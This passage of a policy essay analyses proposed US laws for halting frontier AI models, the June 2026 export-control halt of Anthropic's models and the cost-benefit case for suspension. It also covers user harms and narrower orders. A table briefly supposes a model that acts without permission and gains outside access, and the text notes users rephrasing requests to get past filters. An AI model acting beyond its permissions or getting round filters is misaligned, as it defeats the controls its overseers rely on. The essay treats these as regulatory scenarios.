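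The draft's limits matter more than its choice of decision-maker. Reporters called its thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 people high, and noted that a company the law would regulate had written them. An Anthropic spokesperson called the policies "sensible". Under these thresholds, the government could not halt a model over a lesser material breach, even a willful one.

### The halt of June 2026

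The only large real case came before any of these bills had reached Congress. On June 12, 2026, an export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Access returned in part on June 26, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored full access on July 1.

Export controls give a company much less protection than a license would. When Congress rewrote the export control law in 2018, it exempted decisions made under that law from most of the rules that bind federal agencies, including section 558(c) and the usual right to challenge an agency in court. The department can require an export license from a single company by sending it a letter. Anthropic therefore had no statutory right to a warning, a chance to correct or a hearing, and it had no license conditions it could show it had met.

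Critics saw the halt as licensing without a law, while Anthropic attributed it to the export restrictions. Four months later, the company circulated its draft bill. It connects the draft to its own policy framework, but the clause barring every other official from halting a model would directly address the June halt.

Section 8 would not necessarily have prevented the halt. Its exclusivity clause covers only actions taken, at least in substantial part, because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the department acted because foreigners had access to a sensitive technology, it could keep using export controls and avoid the notice, the hearing and the 45-day limit. Drafters who want a single procedure would have to apply it according to what an order does, such as withdrawing a frontier model from the domestic market, rather than the reason officials give.

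A right to correct first would have required the department to state what was wrong and how to fix it before the models went offline. It might also have spared users the interruption. The restrictions lasted 18 days, well within a default cure period of 30 days. If the two sides could have reached the same terms with the models running, customers would have kept their access throughout.

That argument holds only if the danger was small enough to tolerate for 18 days. Under the break-even rule, with the earlier assumptions of $100 billion for the harm and $200 million a day for taking a widely used product offline, a halt is worthwhile when the daily probability of harm exceeds 1 in 500. If the true probability was 1 in 2,000, leaving the models on would have carried a 0.9 percent chance of disaster over the 18 days, an expected cost of about $900 million, compared with $3.6 billion for the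 halt. At 1 in 200, the expected cost of leaving them on would have been about $9 billion, and the halt would have been right. The department would have to show in its reasons which probability was closer to the truth, and a written finding like the one in section 8 would have required it to commit to an answer.

The whole episode would also have fitted within one provisional order under section 8. Commerce would not have had to publish that order, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and rescissions. No court could have reviewed the order on the facts. Users would have spent 18 days guessing what was happening, until the notice of rescission came out on about June 30.

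### Users who depend on a suspended model

A suspension harms users most in the first few days, before they have found a substitute. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records can go back to summarizing them by hand, slowly and with mistakes. After a week, it may have switched to another company's model. The harm therefore depends more on how suddenly the suspension starts than on how long it lasts, and even 48 hours' warning can prevent much of it.

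Users have little power to demand that warning. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government had stopped paying a nursing home that no longer met its standards, and elderly residents who would have to move asked for a hearing. The Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to one, because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Customers of an AI developer would be in the same position, so any protection has to come from the statute or the license.

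The AI Kill Switch Act does part of this. The developer would have to tell users about an order and how it may affect them, as far as practicable, and the department would have to consider whether stopping a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. When the department writes the rules on what developers must be able to do, it would also have to consider requiring a way to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to warn users, although its Secretary could write an exemption for hospitals into an order.

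A suspension order can take effect in stages. It could close the model to new customers immediately, give existing customers 48 hours to move, and keep emergency services connected until they have a replacement. This works when the danger comes from a few users among many, but not when it comes from the model itself, because a model that might attack a network remains just as dangerous during those 48 hours.

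### Narrower orders

Most dangers come from only part of what a model does, and the regulator can often halt just that part. The table lists possible starting points.

| Source of the danger | Narrower order | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, such as finding flaws in software | Block those requests | Users can get the same help by rephrasing |
| Customers nobody has identified | Serve only verified customers | The danger comes from a verified one |
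| A model that acts without permission | Cut off its tools and internet access but keep text answers | It has already gained access elsewhere |
| A newly released version | Return users to the previous one | The older version has the same fault |
| Exposed model weights | Isolate the storage and keep serving customers | The machines that serve customers are exposed too |

Narrow orders can also fail, because the developer may be unable to carry them out. Export controls in principle limit only what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, but in June the result was a halt for every user. One plausible explanation is that a company that cannot check each user's nationality can be sure of complying only by shutting everyone out.

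Regulators should therefore settle long before an emergency whether a developer can shut down only part of its system. A license could require the developer to be able to switch off one ability, one group of customers, one region or one version without stopping the rest, and to demonstrate this to an auditor every year. The AI Kill Switch Act would require some of this, because a company would have to be able to suspend a single account or a pattern of use as well as the whole system. If a developer can only shut down everything at once, the regulator has to choose between a full halt and no halt, and will sometimes stop too much and sometimes too little.

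The regulator also has to check quickly whether a narrow order is working. A filter against requests for help with hacking can look effective for a day, until users share a way around it. A sensible order would tell the developer from the start how the filter will be tested, such as by an outside team making 200 attempts to get the blocked help, and what result would trigger a wider order. If more than, say, five attempts succeeded, the order would automatically extend to the whole model.
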